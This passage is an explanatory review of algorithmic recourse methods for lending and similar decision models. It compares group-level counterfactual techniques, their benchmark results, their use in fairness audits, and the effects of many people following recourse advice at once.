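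For each group, the search keeps every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on both cost and failures, and better on one of them. The search then combines the surviving options from the two branches. Chatzis and colleagues proved that this produces the complete Pareto front for a given depth, which is the set of summaries whose cost can't be reduced without increasing failures, and vice versa.

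The five applicants show how this works. Suppose the tree can ask one question and the possible actions are to save 1, 3, 5 or 7 thousand more. If the question is whether income is at least 48, the surviving options are:

- **A, B and E:** save 1 (3 thousand in total, two failures) or save 3 (9 thousand, no failures).
- **C and D:** save 1 (2 thousand, two failures), save 5 (10 thousand, one failure) or save 7 (14 thousand, no failures).

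Combining them gives six summaries. After repeating this for every other question about income or savings and discarding the beaten summaries, five outcomes remain.

| Advice | Total extra savings | Refused again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves 1 | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| C saves 5; everyone else saves 1 | 9 | A, B, D |
| A, B and E save 3; C and D save 1 | 11 | C, D |
| C saves 5; everyone else saves 3 | 17 | D |
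| A, B and E save 3; C and D save 7 | 23 | Nobody |

Another summary ties with the one that costs 9 thousand. Under it, A and E save 3, everyone else saves 1, and the lender refuses B, C and D.

A weighted score like that of Kanamori and colleagues cannot find all five outcomes. If each failure counts as much as γ thousand of extra savings, saving 5 thousand in total scores better than saving 9 thousand when γ is below 4, and saving 11 thousand scores better than saving 9 thousand when γ is above 2. Every γ meets at least one of these conditions, so no weight selects the 9 thousand outcome. The 17 thousand outcome can at best tie for first, and only when γ is exactly 6.

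The front also shows that D, who started furthest from approval, is refused in every outcome except the one with the highest cost. SOGAR leaves the user to choose between outcomes, and on one large dataset it returned about 6,000 summaries.

SOGAR's trees are optimal only for a particular list of actions, set of questions and maximum size. If the list had included "save 2" and "save 4" but not "save 3", the least demanding advice that worked for A, B and E would have been to save 4. More actions and finer ranges reduce this problem but enlarge the stored table and the search. Chatzis and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets with many features may exceed the available memory. A user can stop the search early, but then loses the guarantee that the summaries are optimal.

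Methods also differ in whose costs they count. Chatzis and colleagues include everyone who receives advice, so the average cost of the third outcome above is 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2 thousand. Kavouras and colleagues count only people who succeed, which hides the wasted effort of those who act and fail. Their average would be 3 thousand, because A, B and E each save that much.

### One direction, different distances

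All the methods so far give the members of a subgroup the same instruction. GLOBE-CE, the method of Ley and colleagues, gives them the same direction but lets each person go a different distance:

> new profile = x + kδ

The direction, δ, sets which features change and in what proportion. Each person has their own k, the smallest number that gets them approved.

1. Draw many random directions, and scale them so that they all have the same cost.
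2. Apply each one to all the affected people and keep the direction that gets the most of them approved. If the user wants several directions, add the one that helps the most people whom the earlier ones don't reach.
3. For each person, test a range of distances and record the shortest that works. Ley and colleagues considered 1,000 distances enough.

For the five applicants, the direction is "save more" and the distances are 3, 3, 5, 7 and 1 thousand. The total is 19 thousand, the same as for individual advice. This match depends on savings being the only feature that can change. If some applicants found it easier to raise their income, following a single direction would take them more effort than following advice tailored to them.

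The comparison with 23 thousand is also slightly unfair, because GLOBE-CE no longer gives people a shared action. The five applicants receive four different instructions. Kavouras and colleagues object that the method solves a different problem, and that turning its output into actions could produce as many instructions as there are people. This matters less to an auditor, who can take in one direction and a chart of distances at a glance, than to an applicant, who still needs to know their own distance.

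Distances make less sense for categories, since nobody can move halfway from temporary to permanent work. Ley and colleagues represent a category as a row of ones and zeros. With the options unemployed, temporary and permanent, an unemployed person is (1, 0, 0) and a temporary worker is (0, 1, 0). After adding kδ, the largest number determines the new category. Take δ = (0, 0.5, 1):

- The unemployed person becomes (1, 0.5k, k), which counts as permanent once k exceeds 1.
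- The temporary worker becomes (0, 1 + 0.5k, k), which counts as permanent once k exceeds 2.

Ley and colleagues proved that any direction can be read in this way as a list of if-then rules, with a single destination for each feature. As k grows, the rules cover more starting categories. These rules cannot express advice such as "move to any category except this one" or "move to either of these two". The example also shows that k is a poor measure of the effort of changing category, because the rule for unemployed people takes effect at a smaller k than the rule for temporary workers, who are presumably closer to permanent work.

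### Advice for a group chosen in advance

A related family of methods begins with a given group, such as all the applicants rejected by one branch of a bank, and looks for one change, or a few, that would work for its members. Kavouras and colleagues mention work in which Carrizosa and others formulate this search as an exact optimisation problem, and a method called Group-CF, which is designed to help as many members as possible but can recommend changes that are hard to make.

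The aim can also be to use as few explanations as possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys such work, including a "one-for-many" method by Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe. The method uses column generation, which starts with a few candidate explanations and adds a new one only if it could improve the solution, so it avoids listing every candidate at the start. But minimising the number of explanations can require larger changes from the people who follow them. For the five applicants, a single explanation is enough, but all five would have to save 7 thousand.

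The names of these families are inconsistent. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, classes AReS as global, T-CREx as group-wise and GLANCE as both. It describes global methods as looking for a single rule for the whole population, although AReS was designed to give different subgroups different rules.

### Shifting a whole distribution

A bank or public authority may care more about the overall distribution of scores than about the decision on any one person. A distributional counterfactual describes how a population's features could change so that the model's outputs follow a target distribution. You et al. (2025) proposed this approach, and *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao et al., 2026) extended it to models that the original algorithm could not handle.

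The approach measures the gap between two distributions by optimal transport, which finds the way of moving one set of values onto another with the least overall movement. For single numbers such as scores, this means sorting both sets and matching them in order. The applicants' scores are 46, 50, 54, 54 and 58. If the target scores are 52, 54, 60, 60 and 60, the gaps are 6, 4, 6, 6 and 2, and the average of their squares is 25.6. For profiles with several features, the method projects the profiles onto many lines, measures the gap along each line and averages the results.

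The objective combines two of these distances:

> (1 − η) × distance from the original profiles + η × distance from the target outputs

The first distance penalizes unrealistic changes to the population, the second penalizes outputs far from the target, and η sets the balance between them. A statistical test then checks whether both distances are, with high probability, below preset limits.

The algorithm of You and colleagues follows the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Many models for tabular data, including those built from decision trees, have no usable gradient. DISCOVER uses trial and error instead of a gradient.

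1. Work out how much each person contributes to the objective.
2. Select the k people who contribute most. (Here k is a number of people, not a distance.)
3. Generate several versions of the population in which only these people's features change.
4. Keep the version with the lowest objective, or the current one if none is better.
5. Repeat, and return the result only if it passes the statistical check.

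In the example, nobody has changed yet, so the first distance is zero and the contributions come entirely from the gaps in scores. A, B and D have the largest gaps, so with k = 3 the algorithm would try changing their features first. The limit of k applies to each round separately, so the total number of people who change can exceed k.

Gu and colleagues present the limit as a way to focus on the most influential people, but influence on the objective is different from need. The target in the example requires three scores of 60 and does not specify whose, so A and B could reach the threshold while D rises only to 52 and the lender refuses D again. The output is an edited dataset with no shared instruction, so a decision-maker who wanted to offer recourse would still have to turn the edits into actions and decide whom to ask to take them.

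## How well do population-level recommendations work, and can they reveal discrimination?

In published tests, several methods find a few shared actions that would reverse the decision for almost everyone affected. But these actions often require very large changes, and methods that recommend smaller changes tend to work for fewer people. The evidence that such recommendations can reveal discrimination comes from audits of public datasets and some small user studies.

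### Why results differ between papers

Four research teams have tested AReS, the rule-based method of Rawal and Lakkaraju, on the same public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Each team used a neural network as the lending model.

| Test | Effectiveness | Average cost | What the cost measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | 78% | 2.23 | Difficulty of the changed features |
| Ley and colleagues | 73% | 1.6 | Bins moved |
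| Chatzis and colleagues | 61% | 0.17 | Largest percentile shift |
| Kavouras and colleagues | 52% | 1.0 | Bins moved |

Papers measure the cost of recourse in different units. Ley and colleagues divide each numerical feature into ten equal bins and add up the number of bins moved, so if someone raises their income by two bins and their savings by one, the cost is 3. Chatzis and colleagues count only the largest percentile shift. If the same changes move the person up 30 percentiles in income and 10 in savings, the cost is 0.30, and it would still be 0.30 if their savings stayed the same. Rawal and Lakkaraju add up the difficulty of the features that change, regardless of how far each one moves, so raising income by five bins has the same cost as raising it by two.

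The success rates differ for other reasons. Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed up to 20 rules, while Kavouras and colleagues allowed four actions and used Fast AReS, Ley and colleagues' quicker version of AReS. Each team also trained its own network, with Rawal and Lakkaraju using half of the data and Ley and colleagues using 80%.

Even a comparison within one paper can mislead. Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with methods that advise each person separately. When the German lending model was a logistic regression, AReS had an average cost of 1.28, against 1.69 for the exact individual search of Ustun and colleagues. But shared advice can't be easier to follow than the best individual advice if both draw on the same actions. The individual search probably minimised a different cost from the one Rawal and Lakkaraju used to score it.

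### The price of near-total effectiveness

A comparison is fairer when every method is tested on the same data and models and scored on the same cost. Chatzis and colleagues compared their own method, SOGAR, with five others in this way. They used four datasets and three kinds of model: a neural network, LightGBM and XGBoost, the last two of which combine many decision trees. They split each dataset into ten parts and ran every test ten times, holding out a different part each time.

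The largest dataset, Adult, comes from US census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers treat "more than $50,000" as the favourable decision. The table gives the results for LightGBM. Recourse loss is the share of people for whom the recommended action fails.

| Method | Cost | Recourse loss | Sum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE-CE | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 172 seconds |
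| GLANCE | 0.93 | under 0.01 | 0.93 | 32 seconds |
| T-CREx | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 11 seconds |
| SOGAR | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1,235 seconds |

AReS and counterfactual explanation trees, the two remaining methods, did not finish within the one-hour limit.

GLANCE and GLOBE-CE reverse the decision for practically everyone, but they require changes so large that this is almost meaningless. A cost of 0.93 means that the average person must move at least one feature by 93 percentiles, from near the bottom of the population to near the top. T-CREx recommends much smaller changes, but they fail for 96% of people, compared with 17% for SOGAR.

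SOGAR had the lowest sum of cost and loss on every dataset and model. Chatzis and colleagues treat this sum as their main result, but it depends on a choice to count one more failure per hundred people the same as one more percentile of effort for everybody. If a failure counted about three and a half times as much, GLANCE's result in the table would tie with SOGAR's. SOGAR also had an advantage in the scoring, because it returns thousands of summaries and Chatzis and colleagues reported the one with the lowest sum. A user who cared more about failures could pick a different summary from the same run.

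How well the recommendations work depends at least as much on the model as on the method. On the same census data, SOGAR's best summary had a cost of 0.03 and did not work for 3% of people when the model was a neural network. With XGBoost, it had a cost of 0.30 and did not work for 34%.

Chatzis and colleagues also varied the size of the summaries. Cutting the tree's depth from three questions to two, which leaves at most four subgroups, raised the sum on Adult only from 0.52 to 0.57, and the run took 51 seconds. Using four questions lowered the sum to 0.50 but took more than four hours. Restricting each action to two features instead of three hurt the results far more, raising the failure rate from 17% to 44%. So a few subgroups may be enough, but many people in this dataset need to change three features at once.

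### Other comparisons

GLANCE looks much better in its developers' own tests. Kavouras and colleagues used five datasets and three kinds of model, and limited each method to four actions. The clustering version of GLANCE matched or beat the competing method on both effectiveness and cost in 39 of 72 comparisons, and lost once. In the other 32, one method was more effective and the other had the lower cost, so neither won. The tree version won 30 comparisons and lost two.

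On Adult with a logistic regression, the tree version worked for everyone at an average cost of 0.69 bins, which is hard to reconcile with the 93 percentiles in the other comparison. The models and settings differed, but the units may also explain part of the gap. If 90% of people fall in the lowest of ten equal-width bins, moving to the next bin counts as a change of 1 bin but up to 90 percentiles.

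Kavouras and colleagues consider a set of actions practical if it works for at least 80% of affected people, no matter how large the changes it requires. For applicants for home-equity credit, with XGBoost as the model, the clustering version worked for 99% but required an average change of 20 bins, equivalent to moving two features across their entire range. It still counts as practical under this definition. Group-CF, which Warren and others developed, does not because it worked for 78%, even though it required a change of only 5.6 bins.

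The limit of four actions also put GLOBE-CE at a disadvantage, since it is meant to let each person go a different distance. When the model was a neural network, it worked for 93% of the home-equity applicants in the tests by Ley and colleagues, but for 43% in those by Kavouras and colleagues, where the result varied greatly from one split of the data to another.

*CEL*, the July 2026 benchmark, is useful here because its developers invented none of the population-level methods it tests. It covers 18 datasets and 14 methods, most of which advise individuals. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE again reversed almost every decision. T-CREx again rarely succeeded, but its successful recommendations were more realistic and closer to people's present profiles. AReS worked for only 17% of people on the Adult dataset. The developers attribute this to AReS seeking one fixed change for everyone, but AReS was not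 designed to work that way, so the figure may partly reflect how they set it up.

The benchmark also shows that GLANCE matched the success rates of individual methods but produced less realistic profiles, a drawback that neither bins nor percentiles measure. A shared change that suits the centre of a group can give people at its edges an unusual combination of features.

### Edited records

In all these tests, a computer edits a record and runs the same model on it again. Effectiveness therefore measures what would happen if people made exactly the recommended change, nothing else about them changed, and the decision-maker kept the same model. None of the tests tracked whether people who received the advice tried to act on it, succeeded, and got a different decision when they reapplied.

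The results carry over to other records from the same source. When Chatzis and colleagues applied summaries for an employee dataset to people left out of the search, cost and loss barely changed.

The datasets are another limitation. The German credit data has been in a public archive since 1994 and the Adult data since 1996. Adult records no decisions, because nobody in it applied for anything. An "unfavourable" result is a predicted income of $50,000 or less, and the recommendations describe how to resemble someone who earns more.

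### Equal approval can hide unequal recourse

Comparing approval rates is the usual way to check a model for discrimination between groups. Karimi and colleagues gave a simple example of what this misses. The scores in two groups follow bell curves centred on zero, with a variance of 1 in one group and 10 in the other. The model approves everyone who scores above zero.

It therefore approves half of each group. But refused members of the narrowly spread group are 0.80 points short on average, compared with 2.52 points in the widely spread group, so those in the widely spread group need about three times as much improvement to reverse a refusal.

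Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, turned this into a condition on the model itself. They measure a refused person's distance to the nearest profile that the model would approve, and average it over the refused members of each group:

> | average distance in group 1 − average distance in group 2 | ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap the designer will accept. Training then looks for the model that best fits the data while meeting this condition.

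The hypothetical lender's five applicants illustrate this, with distance measured in extra savings. A, B and E, who have the higher incomes, need 3, 3 and 1 thousand, an average of 2.33 thousand. C and D need 5 and 7 thousand, an average of 6 thousand. The gap between the two averages is 3.67 thousand.

A small gap does not rule out discrimination. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses two more lower-income people, each only 1 thousand short. The lower-income average falls from 6 to 3.5 thousand and the gap shrinks to 1.17 thousand, even though the lender now treats that group worse. In Boxer and Neill's mortgage simulation, a model with equal average recourse costs for men and women likewise wrongly refused far more women. Auditors need to check refusals and recourse separately, because either can be unfair when the other is fair.

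Gupta and colleagues also deliberately left out any restriction on what people can change. Two applicants may be equally far from approval, but if one of them cannot legally open the savings account both need, only the other has recourse.

### Measuring the gap between groups

An audit of recourse depends on how good the recommendations are. Ley and colleagues pointed out that a method that misses the easiest action can make a bias appear where there is none or hide a real one. If two groups both need to save 3 thousand, but the method finds "save 3" for one and "save 5" for the other, the auditor will see discrimination that does not exist. Incomplete coverage has the same effect. If the method finds a recommendation for C but not for D, D is left out of the lower-income group's average, which drops from 6 to 5 thousand.

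FACTS, an auditing framework from some of the researchers behind GLANCE, measures both whether actions work and how much effort they require. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its measures. Equal effectiveness requires the same share of each group to succeed with the available actions. Equal choice requires each group to have the same number of actions that work for at least a set share of its members.

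Suppose the available actions are "save 3" and "save 5", and an action counts as widely effective if it works for at least 60% of a group. Both actions work for all the higher-income applicants, but in the lower-income group only C succeeds, by saving 5. The higher-income group therefore has 100% effectiveness and two widely effective actions, while the lower-income group has 50% effectiveness and none. Neither measure requires an estimate of how hard saving is, which is useful because such estimates are unreliable. But two groups can have the same number of widely effective actions even when every action open to one of them is much harder. FACTS searches the data for subgroups defined by common combinations of features and makes these comparisons within each subgroup, so it can detect a disparity that averages over the whole population would conceal.

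Ezzeddine and colleagues used the same measures to generate recommendations instead of auditing them. Their program learns by trial and error to build a list of up to five actions. It gets a higher score when more people succeed, and a lower one when success rates differ between groups or the recommended changes are large. They first trained the underlying models to treat the groups similarly, so that fair-looking recommendations would not hide an unfair model.

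The table uses a dataset on Alzheimer's disease and shows the share of men and women who succeeded under each of four aims. The paper labels the two groups only by number.

| Aim | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person picks a suitable action | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| One action works for most of both groups | 76% | 79% | 3 |
| Both groups have equal choice | 61.6% | 61.1% | 0.5 |
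| Each person picks, and groups have equal choice | 85% | 86% | 1 |

The most equal result is also the worst for both groups. Combining the individual and group aims avoids most of that loss. In the other two datasets, success rates were between 92% and 100% under every aim, and the gap across the whole population never exceeded 6 points.

These results need some caution. The individual aim is for similar people to receive similar advice, but its measure compares the success rates of groups, which doesn't test this directly. It is also doubtful whether people could carry out some of the recommended actions. In the Alzheimer's data, the changeable features are scores on tests of memory and daily functioning. These scores are signs of the illness, so a person may have no way to raise them, even if a higher score would change the prediction. In a criminal justice dataset, the changeable features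 include a person's age at their latest arrest.

### An audit with thousands of summaries

Chatzis and colleagues used SOGAR to audit a LightGBM model of the Adult data for differences between women and men. The model gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. Part of this difference reflects the data, in which about 11% of women and 31% of men earned more than $50,000. But the model was also less accurate for women who earned that much, classifying 79.2% of them correctly, compared with 90.4% of the men who did.

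The paper gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.64 and compares it with the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. However, 0.64 is the men's rate of unfavourable predictions divided by the women's. The rule concerns favourable outcomes, which went to 13.5% of women and 44.9% of men. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.30, a considerably worse disparity than the paper reports.

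For the 19,199 people with an unfavourable prediction, SOGAR produced 4,142 optimal summaries, each with a different balance between cost and failures. Chatzis and colleagues applied every summary to everyone and averaged the results by sex. The sum of cost and loss was higher for women than for men in 96.4% of the summaries, and in 95.9% when they repeated the test on held-out people. On average, recommendations failed for 67% of women and 60% of men, and the cost was 0.116 for women and 0.094 for men.

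Chatzis and colleagues argue that a disparity this persistent must come from the model rather than from one particular trade-off. This is a good argument that the result wasn't created by choosing a convenient summary. But all 4,142 summaries share one model, one dataset and one list of actions, so they are not 4,142 separate pieces of evidence. Chatzis and colleagues also warn that an audit like this can fail to distinguish bias in the model from poor representation of a group in the data.

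The averages also include many summaries that no decision-maker would use, because their advice fails most people. Among summaries with few failures, the advice failed women less often than men. Women's costs were higher across nearly the whole range, so the difference in cost is the more dependable finding.

GLANCE and GLOBE-CE produce summaries with few failures and high recourse costs, and the overall gap between groups is smallest for summaries of this kind. Chatzis and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on either method would underestimate the disparity. That is true of the model as a whole, but if a lender gave only this kind of advice, its applicants would experience the smaller gap.

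### Can people spot the bias?

A summary is useful for auditing only if its readers draw the right conclusion. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested this with 21 people. They built a model that required members of one racial group to change twice as many features as everyone else. Some participants saw an AReS summary divided by race, and the others saw averages of individual recommendations from a method called AR-LIME. All participants then judged whether the model was biased and, if so, how.

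Of those who saw the AReS summary, 90% detected the bias and 70% described it correctly. Of the ten who saw the averages, two detected it and none could describe it.

The design favoured AReS in two ways. The biased model was a set of two-level rules, the same form AReS produces. AR-LIME is also a weak baseline, because it replaces the model with a simple linear approximation around each person. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's own tests on German credit data with a neural network, AR-LIME's advice worked for only 10% of people.

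The researchers then recruited 36 more people and introduced racial bias into two ordinary models. The percentages are based on nine people for each combination of model and method.

| Model | Detected bias: AReS | Detected bias: averages | Described it: AReS | Described it: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89% | 44% | 56% | 11% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 89% | 67% | 44% |

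With the logistic regression, the advantage in detecting bias disappeared. This may be because a linear approximation suits a linear model, which made the individual recommendations more accurate. If so, part of the benefit in the other tests came from better recommendations rather than from presenting them as a summary. The difference in how many people described the bias, six against four, is too small to be conclusive.

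Every model in these studies was biased, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have been right each time. The results can't show how often a summary would lead people to see bias in a fair model, or to blame the wrong group.

Ley and colleagues came closer to testing this. They recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning, gave half of them explanations from AReS and half from GLOBE-CE, and analysed the answers of eight people in each group. One model was biased against foreign workers. Five of the eight GLOBE-CE users detected the bias and four described it correctly. Only one AReS user detected it, and none described it correctly. GLOBE-CE's costs were close to the true minimum, which the researchers could calculate for this model, while those from AReS were too high to show the bias reliably.

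Their other model was designed to give a false impression of discrimination against women. It had two requirements, one concerning work and property and the other healthcare. Meeting the first cost women 3 and men 2, but 90% of the refused women already met it and lacked only healthcare, at a cost of 1. By contrast, 90% of the refused men had healthcare and needed to meet the first requirement. If the remaining 10% of each group lacked only the other requirement, the average cost was 1.2 for women and 1.9 for men.

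Seven of the eight people using AReS said the recommendations were biased, but none of them described the bias correctly. With GLOBE-CE, seven detected the bias and all seven described it correctly, because its charts showed how many people each rule applied to. Rawal and Lakkaraju had already recommended printing each rule's success rate beside it and treating any apparent bias as a reason to investigate. An auditor also needs to see the number of people behind each rule, since the harshest rule in a summary may apply to almost nobody.

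## What happens when many people follow recommendations at the same time?

If many people act on their recommendations at once, they may compete for the same places, displace people the decision-maker had already accepted, change the data on which it retrains its model, or make its decisions less accurate. Research on these effects consists mainly of mathematical proofs and computer simulations.

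### Eight applicants and three loans

Suppose the hypothetical lender has money for only three loans and gives them to the highest scorers. Three applicants score 61, 63 and 66 and get the loans. The lender then tells A, B, C, D and E how to reach its cutoff of 60.

| What the five do | Total extra savings | Who gets the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 66, 63 and 61 |
| All reach 60 | 19 thousand | 66, 63 and 61 |
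| E reaches 62, the others reach 60 | 20 thousand | 66, 63 and E |
| All reach 62 | 24 thousand | 66, 63 and one of the five |

If all five follow their advice, they save 19 thousand in total and nobody gains a loan. The advice accounts for the cutoff but not for the limited number of loans. E can get a loan by aiming for 62, but then the applicant at 61 loses theirs. If all five try this, they compete for a single loan.

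E's recourse cost leaves out the loss to the applicant at 61. Economists call a side effect like this an externality. O'Brien and Kim (2021), in *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed checking for such effects with two conditions from game theory:

An action meets the social welfare criterion if the sum of everyone's predicted outcomes is higher after it than before. It meets the Pareto criterion if nobody's predicted outcome is lower.

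E's plan to reach 62 fails both conditions if outcomes are measured by the number of loans each person gets, because the total stays at three and one person is worse off. The same is true of any recommendation that gets someone one of a fixed number of loans. Total welfare could still rise, however, if E needs the loan more than the person who loses it.

O'Brien and Kim tested the conditions on records of 3,294 laboratory games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays. Ordinary recourse advice helped the advised player in 434 games, and each time it hurt the opponent and lowered the players' combined payoff. The Pareto condition allowed no recommendations. The social welfare condition alone allowed 2,860, all of which raised the combined payoff but lowered the advised player's own. These results follow from the payoffs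 of the game, so they don't show how often recourse creates such a conflict, but they do show that a decision-maker may have to choose between helping the person advised and helping the group as a whole.

### Competition for places

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated competition over 50 rounds. Each simulation began with 100 applicants. In every round, the ten highest scorers got a place and left, the others received advice on reaching the lowest successful score, and between 8 and 12 newcomers arrived. The researchers measured how often the advice kept its promise:

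> recourse reliability = people who reached the previous cutoff and got a place ÷ people who reached the previous cutoff

In one version, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability fell close to zero when at least half of them acted and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. The cutoff hardly moved, because many of those who acted ended up with the same score. A stable cutoff therefore doesn't prove that the advice still works.

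In other versions of the simulation, people could overshoot or fall short of the target, and reliability was generally better but often erratic. When fewer newcomers arrived than there were places, the cutoff could also fall. The advice then worked, but people who followed it had done more than they needed to. Both the applicants' features and the labels used to train the scoring model were random, so the simulation illustrates how competition works but can't show how often real advice fails.

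Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, used four real datasets and two synthetic ones. The decision-maker accepted the top 40% of applicants before and after recourse, and everyone who could reach the old cutoff within a fixed limit on effort did so. Their effort barely improved their chances compared with doing nothing because, as in the three-loan example, the people already above the cutoff filled the places.

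When the number of places is fixed, better advice can't get everyone accepted. If 40% of applicants get places, at most two-thirds of the 60% who were rejected could later get one, and only if everyone accepted earlier lost theirs. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, found that advice that is best for each person individually can also fail when applicants compete for limited places at several providers. Newer methods therefore plan everyone's recommendations together.

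The results also depend on how many people act. Jabbari tested a policy that allowed for competition by giving selected applicants targets above the old cutoff. In the German credit data, 31.2% of the refused applicants got a place when everyone followed the policy's advice, and 20.9% when half did. Successes fell by only about a third when half as many people acted, because those who acted had fewer rivals.

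### Retraining on changed data

Competition can make recommendations fail even if the scoring model never changes. Retraining can change the model, and the effect depends on what happens to the people who follow the recommendations.

*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 rounds of recourse and retraining on four synthetic and three real datasets. In each round, a random 5% of the people with an unfavourable decision received a recommendation and carried it out. The simulation then labelled them as true members of the favourable class and updated the model.

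On synthetic data where the two classes overlapped, the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points after retraining, even with the recourse methods that affected the model least. The score was measured on people held out of the simulation. The original and retrained models classified up to nearly 25% of people differently. On real data, the largest average fall in F-score was more than 10 points, on a credit-default dataset. Retraining can also change decisions about people who never received recommendations.

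In these simulations, the boundary between refusal and approval can move towards the refused applicants, so later applicants need to change less to be approved. A bank would then lend to more people, but its borrowers would be less creditworthy on average. This effect depends on the bank counting everyone who follows a recommendation as a good borrower. If the bank instead waited to see who repaid, the new data could make it stricter.

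*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined company that screens applicants for programming jobs and finds that qualified people tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Studying for the degree teaches people to program, while GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they already can, and software can fake it. If many applicants follow advice to increase their GitHub activity and do so by inflating it, the retrained model no longer relies on it and rejects them.

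König and colleagues proved that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables, recourse can invalidate itself in only two ways. Either the advice changes an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or the decision or the advice depends on such an effect. The second problem can arise even when the advice is to get a degree. In their example:

1. Half of all applicants have a degree. Of these, 55% are qualified and all are active on GitHub.
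2. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only the qualified are active on GitHub.
3. The company interviews anyone whose profile is at least 50% likely to belong to a qualified person. It therefore refuses only the inactive applicants without a degree, none of whom is qualified.
4. These applicants now get a degree and become active, but this qualifies only about 18% of them.
5. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the share of qualified people among active degree holders falls from 55% to about 43%.

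The retrained model then refuses every active applicant with a degree, including those it would have accepted before retraining. König and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, such failures cannot occur if people are advised to change only what causes them to be qualified. One condition is that the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies.

The researchers compared three methods in simulations where everyone followed the advice: counterfactual explanations, the causal method of Karimi and colleagues, and improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action likely to make the person truly qualified. A third of the retraining data came from people who had acted. In a setting fitted to real college grades, retraining cut these people's acceptance rate by nearly 80% under the first two methods and left it unchanged under improvement-focused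 recourse. The simulations made effects easier to change than causes, which steered the first two methods towards actions that stop working after retraining. The size of the drop therefore reflects an unfavourable case, but the theorem explains why such a drop can happen.

### When recourse makes decisions less accurate

Accuracy can fall even when places are unlimited and the model stays the same. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) proved that recourse raises the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier if people stop at its decision boundary. This holds for any nonzero share of people who act.

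The model is least certain at the decision boundary. Someone it refuses might have a 90% chance of defaulting, so the refusal is probably correct. Someone at the boundary has a 50% chance of defaulting, so approving them is wrong half the time. In one example, the classifier refuses half the population, and all of them move to the boundary and become more likely to repay. Errors among them then amount to 25% of the whole population, and errors among the other half add about 6%. The total error rate rises from about 12%, which the paper rounds to 0.1, to 31%. If people changed only their features and not their chance of repaying, it would reach 50%.

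Experiments with less accurate classifiers mostly gave the same result, with some exceptions. On census data, one classifier's error rate rose from 18% to 76% with the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues, while another's fell from 15% to 5%. Nobody knows what would have happened to the real people in the data after such changes, so Fokkema and colleagues used a separate model to estimate it. In their synthetic data, giving recourse to more people generally produced a larger rise in errors.

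Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error rate, which is a questionable measure of harm. Suppose ten applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying a loan. If the lender refuses them all, it makes one mistake on average. If they improve their chances to 50% and the lender accepts them all, it makes five mistakes on average, but five people also get loans that they repay.

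*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) instead measures repaid loans minus defaults. The lender scores zero in both cases, since five repayments cancel out five defaults. The paper proves that actions that really improve people raise this score on average, provided the people the model approves are more likely to repay than to default. The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because correct refusals improve the error rate but not this score. Neither measure includes the harm a default does to the borrower.

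### Harm to people near the cutoff

A decision-maker that expects people to act on recourse may raise its cutoff in advance. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, if people change their features without really improving, the decision-maker can at best match its original accuracy. It can do so by raising the cutoff until recourse no longer changes who gets accepted, which wastes all the effort people put in. If people do improve, the same strategy can make decisions more accurate, but it disadvantages those who would otherwise have qualified without doing anything.

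Suppose the hypothetical lender has no limit on loans, and anyone up to 4 points short of the cutoff will save enough to reach it. If the cutoff rose from 60 to 64, the same three people would get loans, but the applicant at 61 would first have to save another 1.5 thousand and the applicant at 63 another 0.5 thousand.

Olckers and Walsh (2026) proved in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* that a profit-seeking lender can harm applicants in this way even when it deals with each one separately. In their model, the lender estimates the chance that an applicant will be profitable, then accepts, refuses or makes acceptance conditional on a requirement such as reducing debt. Completing the requirement makes the applicant more valuable to the lender. The requirement also screens applicants, because unprofitable ones tend to find it harder to complete. Applicants complete it only if being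 accepted is worth the cost to them.

In the numerical example, a profitable applicant earns the lender 1 and an unprofitable one costs it 1.5. The lender therefore breaks even on average when an applicant has a 60% chance of being profitable.

| Chance that the applicant is profitable | Decision without recourse | Decision with recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36.2% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 36.2% to 60% | Refuse | Conditional offer |
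| 60% to 66.1% | Accept | Conditional offer |
| 66.1% or more | Accept | Accept |

Applicants just below 60% gain a chance of acceptance, while those just above it are no longer certain to be accepted. With the example's figures, only about 21% to 27% of the people in the third row would complete the requirement. The parameters are invented, so these percentages are not estimates for any real lender. The general result also assumes that the available requirements cannot offset the loss on an unprofitable applicant or screen out all such applicants.

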